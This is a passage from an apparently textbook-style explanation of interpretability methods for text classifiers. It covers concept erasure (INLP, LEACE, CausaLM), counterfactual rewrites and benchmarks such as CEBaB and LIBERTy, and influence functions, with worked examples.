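|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| One round of INLP | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

If a class's score is the second activation, it doesn't depend on gender, and both people score 1. After one round of INLP, the woman scores 2 and the man scores 0. An analyst who saw the predictions change would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender. The second round removes gender from the vectors, but it also removes all the other information in them.

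Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even in much more favourable conditions. In their setting, separate activations encode gender and profession, and the gender activations alone predict gender perfectly. A classifier trained to predict gender may still put weight on profession if profession happens to predict gender for the few examples closest to the boundary, because this moves those examples further from the boundary. The projection then mixes the two concepts. When they applied INLP to classifiers that didn't use the concept at all, it either made the classifiers use it or lowered their accuracy. Amnesic probing treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the classifier used the concept, so they count it among the flawed methods.

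One remedy, as with concept activation vectors, is to use averages instead of a trained classifier. *Mean projection* removes the direction that runs from one group's average representation to the other's. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

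*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains why making the group averages equal removes all the information a linear classifier could use to predict a concept. A linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it gives to the group's average vector. For the usual (convex) loss functions, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the average score. So if women and men have the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best one that ignores the input. Conversely, if no linear classifier can do better than that, the two averages must be equal.

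Many edits do that, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance:

h′ = h − M⁺PM(h − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. M rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, the edit always moves h along the difference between the group averages, and the correlations between activations determine how far. In the example, LEACE uses the second activation to calculate how much of the first is due to t and keeps that part, whereas mean projection sets the whole first activation to zero.

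Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with both methods. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still didn't hide the concept completely, while LEACE removed 17. INLP had its largest effect in layer 6 of BERT, whereas the effect of LEACE was mild until layer 8 and largest in layer 11. The earlier conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech may therefore have come largely from the damage INLP did to the representation.

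*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends replacing INLP with either mean projection or LEACE. It describes mean projection as simple but heuristic, and LEACE as better grounded but slower to compute. Their guarantees differ less than this suggests, because Belrose and colleagues' theorem implies that mean projection, properly set up, also removes all linear information about the concept. LEACE does so with a smaller change to the representation.

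### Concepts that go together

No choice of projection solves the problem of correlated concepts, because hiding a concept such as gender requires every activation to have the same average for women and men. Suppose 9 of 100 women and 1 of 100 men are paralegals, and one activation is 1 for paralegals and 0 for everyone else. Its average is 0.09 for women and 0.01 for men. Hiding gender requires removing this difference, even though the activation only represents a profession. If h consists of this activation alone, LEACE has to set it to 0.05 for everybody, which erases the information about profession.

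The damage is much smaller if another activation encodes gender directly. LEACE then sets the gender activation to its average and changes the paralegal activation by only 0.04, lowering it for women and raising it for men. The extent to which removal confuses two concepts therefore depends on how separately the network represents them, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed some of this in a version of their biography classifier that used word counts. The words whose weights changed most included "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but also some with no apparent connection to gender. To hide gender within professions too, they had trained the gender classifier in each round on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. This should also make profession less useful as a clue to gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise distinguishes hiding an attribute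 in the whole dataset from hiding it within each class. It also describes SPLINCE, a linear method that hides the concept while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label.

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, let the analyst name a related concept that the network should keep. They don't edit h. Instead they continue BERT's general training with two additional classifiers, one for the concept to forget and one for the concept to keep:

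loss = L(words) + L(sentences) + L(keep) − λ L(forget)

The first two terms are BERT's original training tasks. The minus sign applies only to the encoder, so while the "forget" classifier learns to detect gender, for instance, the encoder learns to produce representations from which the classifier can't detect it. Training with the "keep" classifier encourages the encoder to still represent race. Feder and colleagues then train one task classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered one, and add up the absolute differences between their class probabilities. If the first gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect for that text is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

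To check the estimates, they generated 33,738 sentences about people's moods, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". They made a counterpart for each by changing the name and pronouns, and measured how much the original classifier's probabilities differed between the two. In the skewed data, gender or race correlated with the mood label.

| Concept and training data | Effect of changing the text | CausaLM | INLP |
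|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, skewed | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, skewed | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were off by at most 0.039, while INLP's were far too high. Feder and colleagues suggest this is because INLP doesn't protect related concepts, but they also used a different classification algorithm with INLP, which could account for part of the difference.

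The agreement between CausaLM and the measured effects is also a little surprising. Changing "Sara" to "Dan" replaces one gender with another, whereas CausaLM removes gender. If a classifier without gender information gave probabilities halfway between those for Sara and Dan, the removal effect would be half the replacement effect. CausaLM's estimates may be higher because two separately trained classifiers always give somewhat different probabilities, and averaging the absolute differences doesn't cancel this out. This would also explain why its estimate for race in the balanced data is three times the measured effect.

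Like a leave-one-out effect, the comparison also partly describes the training procedure. And the method protects only the confounders that someone has named.

### Traces that a linear classifier misses

Ravfogel and colleagues altered word vectors until a linear classifier could only guess the words' gender associations, but a small neural network could still recover them from the same vectors with 85.0% accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation is −2 or 2 for women and −1 or 1 for men, with the two values equally common within each group. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the activation unchanged, but its absolute value still distinguishes women from men every time, and a later layer can easily compute it.

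Even the last layer, which is linear, can treat the groups differently here. If it chooses paralegal whenever the activation exceeds 1.5, it does so for half of the women and none of the men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that a linear score can still be informative about how people rank when the averages are equal. An unchanged prediction after linear removal is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the last layer didn't use the concept.

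To remove nonlinearly encoded information about a concept, Iskander and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, train a neural network to detect the concept, use its gradients to move each vector to the network's decision boundary, and then repeat the process with a new network. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes nonlinear removal as a largely open problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the concept gradually and track how much useful information is lost with it. They report that less is lost in more capable models, whose representations keep concepts more separate.

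These methods mainly serve fairness and privacy, and some don't suit explanation. According to *MANCE* (2026), another paper on concept removal, Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input. The classifier's original last layer couldn't process such an output, so one would have to train a new layer.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reliably hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. An ordinary text classifier is unlikely to encrypt gender, so the more practical worry is that a method hides the concept from the classifiers its designers tried but not from others. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier methods built around one type of nonlinear function did not generalise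 well to other types.

### Use in earlier layers

Deleting gender from h does not undo what earlier layers have already done with it, such as strengthening the activations for "paralegal". Earlier layers also appear to have used the phrase boundaries that Elazar and colleagues removed. Removing the boundaries from the last layer did not hurt the model's word predictions. When the predicted word was hidden, removing them from the middle layers did, and the losses were largest in layers 5 and 7 for the start of a phrase and layer 6 for the end.

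A concept removed from an early layer can still be detectable in later ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers detected it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The later layers presumably rebuilt it from nonlinear traces.

Belrose and colleagues respond with *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE to every layer in turn. Each edit changes what reaches the next layer, so they compute it from activations that have already passed through the earlier edits. INLP removes too much to be used this way, and after several layers the network produces gibberish.

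Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part of speech from several language models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.90). Belrose and colleagues infer that using SAL alone would have exaggerated the importance of part of speech. LEACE could also exaggerate it, to a lesser degree, because the experiment has no known correct answer.

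### Vectors that no text produces

Suppose the gender activation in the first example is 2 for every woman and −2 for every man. The projection sets it to 0, and LEACE sets it to the average, which is 0.8 if 70% of the biographies describe women. No biography produces either value. The choice between them affects the prediction even when the last layer is linear. With w = (1, 1), the probability of paralegal is 0.73 if the activation becomes 0 and 0.86 if it becomes 0.8.

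Elazar and colleagues removed random directions from BERT's representations, which gives some idea of how much unusual vectors matter in general. Removing 22 to 36 directions hardly affected BERT, while removing 738 ruined it. LEACE removes one direction for a concept with two values, so it should do little general damage. But the edited vector can lie very close to the original and still fall in the gap between the two groups.

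*MANCE* addresses this by restricting any existing removal method to changes that keep the vector among those the network naturally produces. It reports more precise edits in many settings. However, the network may not naturally produce any vector that lacks the concept. For example, nearly every English biography contains a pronoun, so the network may have no ordinary representation of a person whose gender the text leaves open.

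Replacing the concept avoids that difficulty. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) computes a representation that is independent of the concept, then decodes it using any value of the concept the user chooses. An analyst could decode the same biography once as a woman's and once as a man's and compare the classifier's labels. The paper claims guarantees against nonlinear detectors, which it says earlier nonlinear methods largely lack. For the comparison to explain the classifier's decision, the decoder also has to reproduce the rest of h accurately, because any error there would be mistaken for an effect of gender.

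### Removing several concepts at once

When two concepts are each enough for a label, as two words of praise in a review can be, removing only one of them doesn't change the label. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) therefore searches for sets of concepts in image classifiers. An *abductive* explanation is a smallest set that is sufficient for the prediction, and a *contrastive* explanation is a smallest set whose removal changes it. These criteria resemble the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for highlights, except that a set either meets them or doesn't.

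For one group of ship images, "harbour" was sufficient by itself. For some of the images, the method had to erase two concepts together to change the prediction, apparently the presence of "bay" and the absence of "countryside". Images with the same label had different explanations, which an average over the class, such as a TCAV score, would hide.

With n concepts there are 2ⁿ sets to consider. The paper shows that the definitions become simpler if the part of the network that turns concepts into a label is monotonic, meaning roughly that more of a concept never pushes the output in the opposite direction. Trained networks are not always monotonic in this way. The search also assumes that erasing "bay" leaves "harbour" intact. If the two share a direction, the method may report that one concept is enough when it has removed both.

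## Rewriting the input to change a concept

An analyst can change a concept in the input text instead of in the network's activations, by rewriting the text as its author would have written it if the concept had been different. The difference between the classifier's outputs on the two texts measures the concept's effect. This method needs no access to the weights or activations. The change also passes through every layer, so the measurement includes the effect of a concept that only the early layers use.

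### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the measure for image classifiers. If f(x) is the classifier's output and C is a concept that an image either shows (1) or lacks (0), then

CaCE(C) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

The causal concept effect is the network's average output with the concept put into every image, minus its average output with the concept taken out. Comparing images that happen to show the concept with images that don't can give a very different answer. In one experiment by Goyal and colleagues, each image contains a single bar, and the network has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar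 didn't change the network's prediction, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero, yet TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation caused this high score. Since TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities, a sensitivity to colour too weak to affect any decision could also be responsible.

The average can hide effects that cancel out. If a concept raises the probability of a class by 0.3 for half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, its causal concept effect is zero. Explaining one decision therefore takes a version for a single text, which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define as

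ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(x′) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

Here u stands for everything else that shaped the text, such as what the diner ate and how she writes. Nobody can repeat her evening with a different waiter, so in practice the effect is estimated as f(x̃) − f(x), where x̃ is a rewritten text.

Abraham and colleagues illustrate their data with a toy review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." If only the verdict on the service changes, it becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." Suppose a classifier gives the two texts these probabilities for each rating:

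| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude waiter | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Friendly waiter | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.46 |
| Effect | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.15 | +0.45 | +0.83 |

Changing the service changed the classifier's predicted rating by 0.83 stars, or by one star if only the most likely rating counts. Although the sentence has only seven words, the rewrite could not change the service alone. It also had to replace "but" with "and", because calling the waiter friendly no longer contrasts with what the sentence says about the lobster.

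### Rewrites by people

People can make such changes without a theory of how to make them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers 65 cents per text to reverse the verdicts of film reviews. Each new text had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced a rating of 3 out of 10 with 8 out of 10, and others put scare quotes around the praise.

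A small recurrent network trained on the original reviews correctly labelled 79.3% of the originals but only 55.7% of the rewrites. It had presumably relied on features the editors left unchanged, such as the film's genre. BERT did better on the reviews, but its accuracy on SNLI inference pairs fell by more than 30 points when editors rewrote the premise.

Two people rarely rewrite a review in the same way. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two editors and measured the overlap between their edits, dividing the number of positions both had changed by the number either had changed. If one editor changes words 1, 2 and 3 and the other changes words 3 and 4, the overlap is 1/4. The average was 25.5%, ranging from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. This probably overstates the disagreement, since two editors can express the same verdict in different places. But a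 long text has no single counterfactual, and the measured effect may depend on who rewrote it.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) uses small edits to test models more strictly. A contrast set is a sample of texts close to the original, each with its correct label, and a model passes only if it labels all of them correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently for each text, would pass about 66% of sets of four. The test checks whether the model's labels are correct, but it doesn't measure how much each edit changes the model's output, which is needed to explain a decision.

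Reversing the sentiment of a film review changes its verdicts on the plot, the acting and the ending all at once. To find the effect of one verdict, the editor has to change only that one.

### CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB dataset by asking crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit was meant to make one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and to keep everything else the same. The dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. The majority label matched the editor's goal for 99% of the edits.

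The ratings show how much each aspect matters to people, and a classifier's predictions for the same kind of edits show how much it matters to the classifier. These are the average changes in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

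Abraham and colleagues find that BERT's weighting of the concepts aligns well with people's, and both put the concepts in the same order. But BERT seems to give service nearly 50% more weight than people do. A faithful explanation has to report BERT's figure, even though the human figure is closer to how diners judge restaurants.

Abraham and colleagues test an explanation method by using it to estimate the effect of an edit without access to the edited text. They then measure the distance between that estimate and the actual change in the classifier's probabilities. One distance compares only the direction of the estimated and actual changes, another only their size, and a third both. In the lobster example, a method that predicted half of each change would get the direction right but underestimate the size by about 0.27.

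They compared six methods, including TCAV, INLP and CausaLM, with a simple baseline. As the counterfactual, the baseline uses another original review whose aspects have the values the edited review would have. For the lobster review, it would pick any review that praises the food, decor and service and doesn't mention noise. For a BERT classifier of star ratings, no method clearly beat this baseline. INLP tied with it on direction, and S-Learner, which predicts the classifier's output from the aspect labels, matched the best result on at least one measure.

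The comparison is weaker evidence against TCAV, INLP and CausaLM than it looks, because the methods used different information and estimated different quantities. The baseline used the aspect's new value and a separate model's predictions of the other aspects' values, while TCAV used neither. INLP and CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, but many of the edits replaced bad service with good. TCAV returns a slope, whose size need not match a change in probability. Still, the baseline's success shows that real texts can be surprisingly good evidence about a classifier, even when they come from reviews of a different restaurant.

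### Rewriting by language models, and matching

Having people edit the text is slow and expensive, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT instead in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. The prompt names the concept to change and its new value, and lists other concepts to keep fixed. To get that list, someone first has to draw a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which.

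Their cheaper method is *matching*, which searches a pool of existing texts for the best substitute. To estimate the effect of good service, it considers only reviews that praise the service, and picks the one whose representation φ is most similar to that of the original:

match(x) = the x′ with C = c′ that maximises cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

An ordinary language model may represent two reviews as similar because both mention lobster. Gat and colleagues therefore train the encoder φ to move each review closer to ChatGPT's rewrites of it and to real reviews that agree on the other aspects. The training also moves the review away from rewrites that changed the wrong aspect, such as one that drops the decor. The method uses ChatGPT only during training, and matching is then up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

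The table shows the error on CEBaB, averaged over five classifiers and the three distances. A lower error is better. The second column averages the estimates from ten rewrites or matches.

| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
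| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Review with the right aspect values (CEBaB's baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting clearly gives the best results. Matching does worse mostly because its pool of about 700 reviews seldom contains a close counterpart. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, matching's error fell to 0.09, so the encoder can pick out a good counterfactual when the pool contains one. Averaging helps every method, and averaging over ten random reviews works almost as well as using one carefully chosen match.

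The first row is a reason for caution about the benchmark, because a method can score well on CEBaB by imitating how crowdworkers edit. T5 is much smaller than ChatGPT, but it was trained on pairs of reviews and human edits, and the test compares every method with human edits.

### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with a *structural causal model* and GPT-4o. The model is a set of equations that calculate each concept's value from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text of 300 to 350 words from these values, following a template and a short description of an invented author. To make the counterfactual, a program changes one concept, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same noise, template and author. GPT-4o runs without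 randomness, so the same values always give the same text.

There are three datasets: interviews with nurses, from which a classifier predicts workplace violence; posts describing symptoms, from which it predicts a disease; and personal statements by job applicants, which it grades. For the applicants, the equation for education is

education = round(0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise)

with the result limited to the range from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Women have the value 0 and men 1, and race is a number from 0 to 3. Take a woman with race 2, age group 1 and noise of 0.1. Her total is 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. As a man she would have a total of 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's. The male version of her statement therefore describes a better-educated person. Toker and colleagues don't claim that the world works this way, and a test of explanations doesn't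 need it to.

They explained five classifiers and measured an error and an order score. The error is the same kind of distance as in CEBaB. The order score is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly ranks two concept changes by how much they raise a class's probability, so random answers would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
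|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the classifier's task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching on exact concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

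Rewriting now does worse than every form of matching, the reverse of the ranking on CEBaB. Gat and colleagues proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always put effects in the right order if the counterfactuals get the same predictions, on average, as real interventions would. Gemini's rewrites evidently don't meet this condition.

Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by what scores well on each benchmark. A language model edits text much as a person does, which is enough for CEBaB, but it has no access to the equations. The texts available for matching were generated from those equations and so carry information about them. This gives matching a real advantage, though a partly artificial one, because nobody could guess that the value for race adds 0.4 to someone's education. The equations also can't be the whole explanation. Most symptoms in the disease data have no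 effect on other symptoms, so a rewriter hardly needs the equations there, yet Gemini's order score was lowest on that dataset, at 0.36.

The best matching method uses a DeBERTa encoder trained on the classifier's task. This gives it an advantage when the classifier being explained is also a DeBERTa model trained on that task, and this is where it does by far the best. Its lead over the other forms of matching is small for GPT-4o.

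The same pairs of texts can show how strongly a classifier reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 respond little to demographic concepts, and attribute this to deliberate training against bias. Their figures for GPT-4o are more mixed. Changing a nurse's race in the text moved GPT-4o's probabilities by 0.724 in total, more than those of any other classifier. GPT-4o also reacted less than DeBERTa to general weakness, a symptom that developers would have no reason to train a model to ignore (0.215 against 0.415).

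### What else should change with gender?

Imagine a biography of a Ms. Hart, an attorney who went to a women's college, chairs a women's bar association and worked part-time while her children were small. Someone wants to know how her gender affected the label. Suppose the classifier responds to three male versions like this:

| Version | Probability of attorney | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | – |
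| Pronouns and title changed | 0.71 | +0.01 |
| College and association changed too | 0.74 | +0.04 |
| Part-time years changed to full-time as well | 0.82 | +0.12 |

Each of these versions is a valid answer. The first changes the least, but it describes a man who went to a women's college, which is rare or absent in the classifier's training data. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all others stay the same, and note that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. A women's college is such a case because it is both part of her education and a sign of her gender. The last version is an ordinary biography, but it depends on a claim about society, namely that she would have worked full-time if she had been a man.

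In causal terms, the part-time years are a *mediator*, because gender influences them and they influence the text. Under the usual rule, given by Gat and colleagues, a rewrite should always keep *confounders* (common causes of the concept and the text) fixed. It should keep mediators fixed when measuring the concept's *direct* effect and let them change when measuring its *total* effect.

The notation do(C = c′) can stand for a total effect or a direct one. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a lawn sprinkler that still makes the pavement slippery when somebody sets it by hand. On that reading, which Toker and colleagues follow, setting someone's gender also changes whatever depends on it. In Goyal and colleagues' equations, the concepts get their values together and the intervention then overwrites one of them, so the others stay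 as they were. Toker and colleagues therefore define a total effect and Goyal and colleagues a direct one, under the same name and with nearly the same formula. The difference hardly arises in CEBaB, because its causal graph has no arrows from one aspect to another.

For a charge of discrimination, the direct effect usually matters more, because the complaint is that a man with the same record would have got a different label. The total effect also includes differences in the label that arise because gender shaped the record. In Toker and colleagues' job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it. A classifier that ignored every pronoun could therefore still show a large total effect of gender because it responded to applicants' degrees.

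Whoever writes a counterfactual has to choose what else to change along with the concept, and may not report that choice. Kaushik and colleagues cite two programs that swap gendered words. One leaves first names alone, even when a pronoun refers to the same person, while the other swaps the names too. In one of Toker and colleagues' examples, a male nurse called James becomes a woman, and the equations also move her from psychiatry to intensive care, so that change is recorded. But GPT-4o also made a change that the equations didn't require. James had first trained as a registered nurse and then found his calling as a licensed practical nurse, whereas the woman trained as a practical nurse from the start, to get into the field quickly. Any effect of this different career on the prediction counts as an effect of gender.

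Explicit instructions help less than one would hope. Toker and colleagues gave Gemini four different prompts for rewriting job applications:

| Instruction | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Change the concept (nothing else specified) | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Keep all other concepts fixed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Keep confounders fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Keep confounders fixed, let mediators vary | 0.57 | 0.54 |

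They call the last prompt the best and use it in their other experiments, but by these numbers the second is better on both measures. This is odd, because the reference effects include changes in the mediators. Perhaps Gemini predicted those changes so badly that leaving the mediators unchanged was more accurate.

Checking the rewrites is a partial safeguard. Gat and colleagues used small classifiers to filter the ChatGPT texts for training their matcher, discarding any in which an aspect that should have stayed fixed had changed. Such a filter can catch only changes in concepts that someone has listed, so it would miss a change in James's training, which wasn't on any list.

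### Compared with editing activations

A good rewrite is in distribution, which an edited activation vector often isn't, but it is less specific. LEACE makes the smallest edit it can, whereas a rewritten biography may differ from the original in dozens of words, only some of which relate to gender.

Smaller edits change less besides the concept, but they make the text less natural. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, so they generate looser rewrites with more varied language. Sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites sometimes did better than classifiers trained on human-made counterfactuals. But looser rewrites are harder to use as explanations, because each additional change could also have caused the new prediction.

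Language models also have their own writing style, which may affect the classifier. Averaging over ten rewrites doesn't remove this influence, because all ten share it. One could measure it by having the model rewrite the biography without changing the person's gender, a control similar to the random directions in amnesic probing. If this rewrite alone moves the probability of attorney by 0.03, most of a measured gender effect of 0.04 may come from the rewriting itself.

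## Influence functions: estimating the effect of one training example

Rewriting a biography can show that a classifier responds to gender, but not which training examples caused it to. Measuring the leave-one-out effects of 10,000 examples directly would require retraining the classifier 10,000 times. *Influence functions*, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, estimate all of these effects from the trained classifier. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural networks.

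### From one example's weight to the test loss

Training searches for the parameters θ (the network's weights, listed as one long vector) that give the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ)

Here z_i is an example together with its label, and L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives that label. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise R(θ). Every example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing an example z means lowering its weight to zero. Koh and Liang first consider adding a tiny weight ε to z, so that training would minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and work out how fast the best parameters change with ε.

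This takes two kinds of derivative. The *gradient* ∇L(z, θ) contains the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The *Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measure how each slope of R changes as each parameter changes.

At θ̂ the gradient of R is zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the average loss further. The extra weight on z adds a slope of ε∇L(z, θ̂). If the parameters then move by Δ, the slope of R changes by about HΔ, and the new best parameters are where the two cancel:

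HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting Δ by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on the prediction:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive result means the test loss would rise without z, so z supports the label in z_test. Many papers instead report the effect of increasing z's weight, which reverses the sign. To explain a mistake, z_test must have the label the classifier chose rather than the correct one.

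The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the other training examples. If the curvature is 10 along one parameter and 0.1 along another, removing an example with a gradient of (1, 1) moves the first parameter by 0.1/n and the second by 10/n, because the rest of the data constrain the first much more than the second. Koh and Liang illustrate this with a linear classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Leaving out H⁻¹ made every 7 in the training set look helpful for recognising a 7 in the test set, but many of the harmful images were also 7s that, by the classifier's measure, had little in common with the test image.

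A training example's influence also depends on the size of its own gradient, which in this kind of classifier is proportional to one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the example's label. Other things being equal, an example whose label has a probability of 0.60 has forty times as much influence as one whose label has a probability of 0.99. Odd and mislabelled examples tend to rank high for this reason.

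### A check on four numbers

The formula is easy to test when the model is a single number θ and the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6. With the loss ½(z − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is θ − z = −3, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing 6 will change θ by (1/4) × 1 × (−3) = −0.75. The actual change is −1, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The true move is larger than the formula's estimate by a factor of n/(n − 1), here 4/3. The formula uses the curvature of the full data, but removing the example also removes its share of the curvature, which leaves 3/4 of the total. With 10,000 examples the factor would be 1.0001.

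Estimating the change in test loss from the change in parameters adds another error. For a test value of 4, the loss rises by 1.5, from 0.5 before the removal to 2 afterwards, but the formula predicts a rise of 0.75. Even with the correct parameter change of −1, it would predict a rise of only 1, because it uses the slope of the loss at θ = 3 and ignores that the loss gets steeper as θ falls. This error also shrinks when removing a single example hardly changes the parameters.

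A large dataset doesn't always keep the errors small. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) analyses a regression that has to learn the rule y = x₁ + x₂ from data in which x₂ is zero at every point but one. That point is (0, c), with label c, and training penalises large weights with strength λ. If c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the model learns a weight of 1/1.1 = 0.91 for x₂. Without that point, the weight would be zero. The paper's exact decomposition of the model's predictions correctly attributes the entire weight on x₂ to that point.

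The influence formula is much less accurate on the same example. It predicts that removing the point would lower the weight by only 0.08, about an eleventh of the true effect, regardless of how many other points there are. The estimate is too small because the model already fits the point well, which makes the point's gradient small, and because the point supplies nearly all the curvature in its own direction. Similarly, if a text classifier learned a rare word from a single biography, the formula might rank that biography's influence low because the classifier had learned it so well.

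### Avoiding the inverse

For a network with 100 million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁶ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid forming it. The formula only requires the vector s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test), which they compute once for each test input. For each training example, they then compute the gradient of its loss and take the dot product with s.

To find s, they use the fact that multiplying H by a vector v is cheap. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, and computing it takes about as long as computing a gradient. Repeating the following step turns products with H into a product with H⁻¹:

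r_j = v + (I − H)r_{j−1}, starting from r₀ = v

With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and v = 1, the steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. This works if the curvature lies between 0 and 1 in every direction, and rescaling the loss can keep it below 1. Each step can use the Hessian of one randomly chosen example instead of the average. This makes the result noisy, so Koh and Liang average several runs. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results, and even a single run identified the most influential images.

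### What the theory assumes

The derivation assumes that the average loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training reached that point. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, with a curvature of −0.1 for example, the repeated step gives 1, 2.1, 3.31 and so on, growing without limit.

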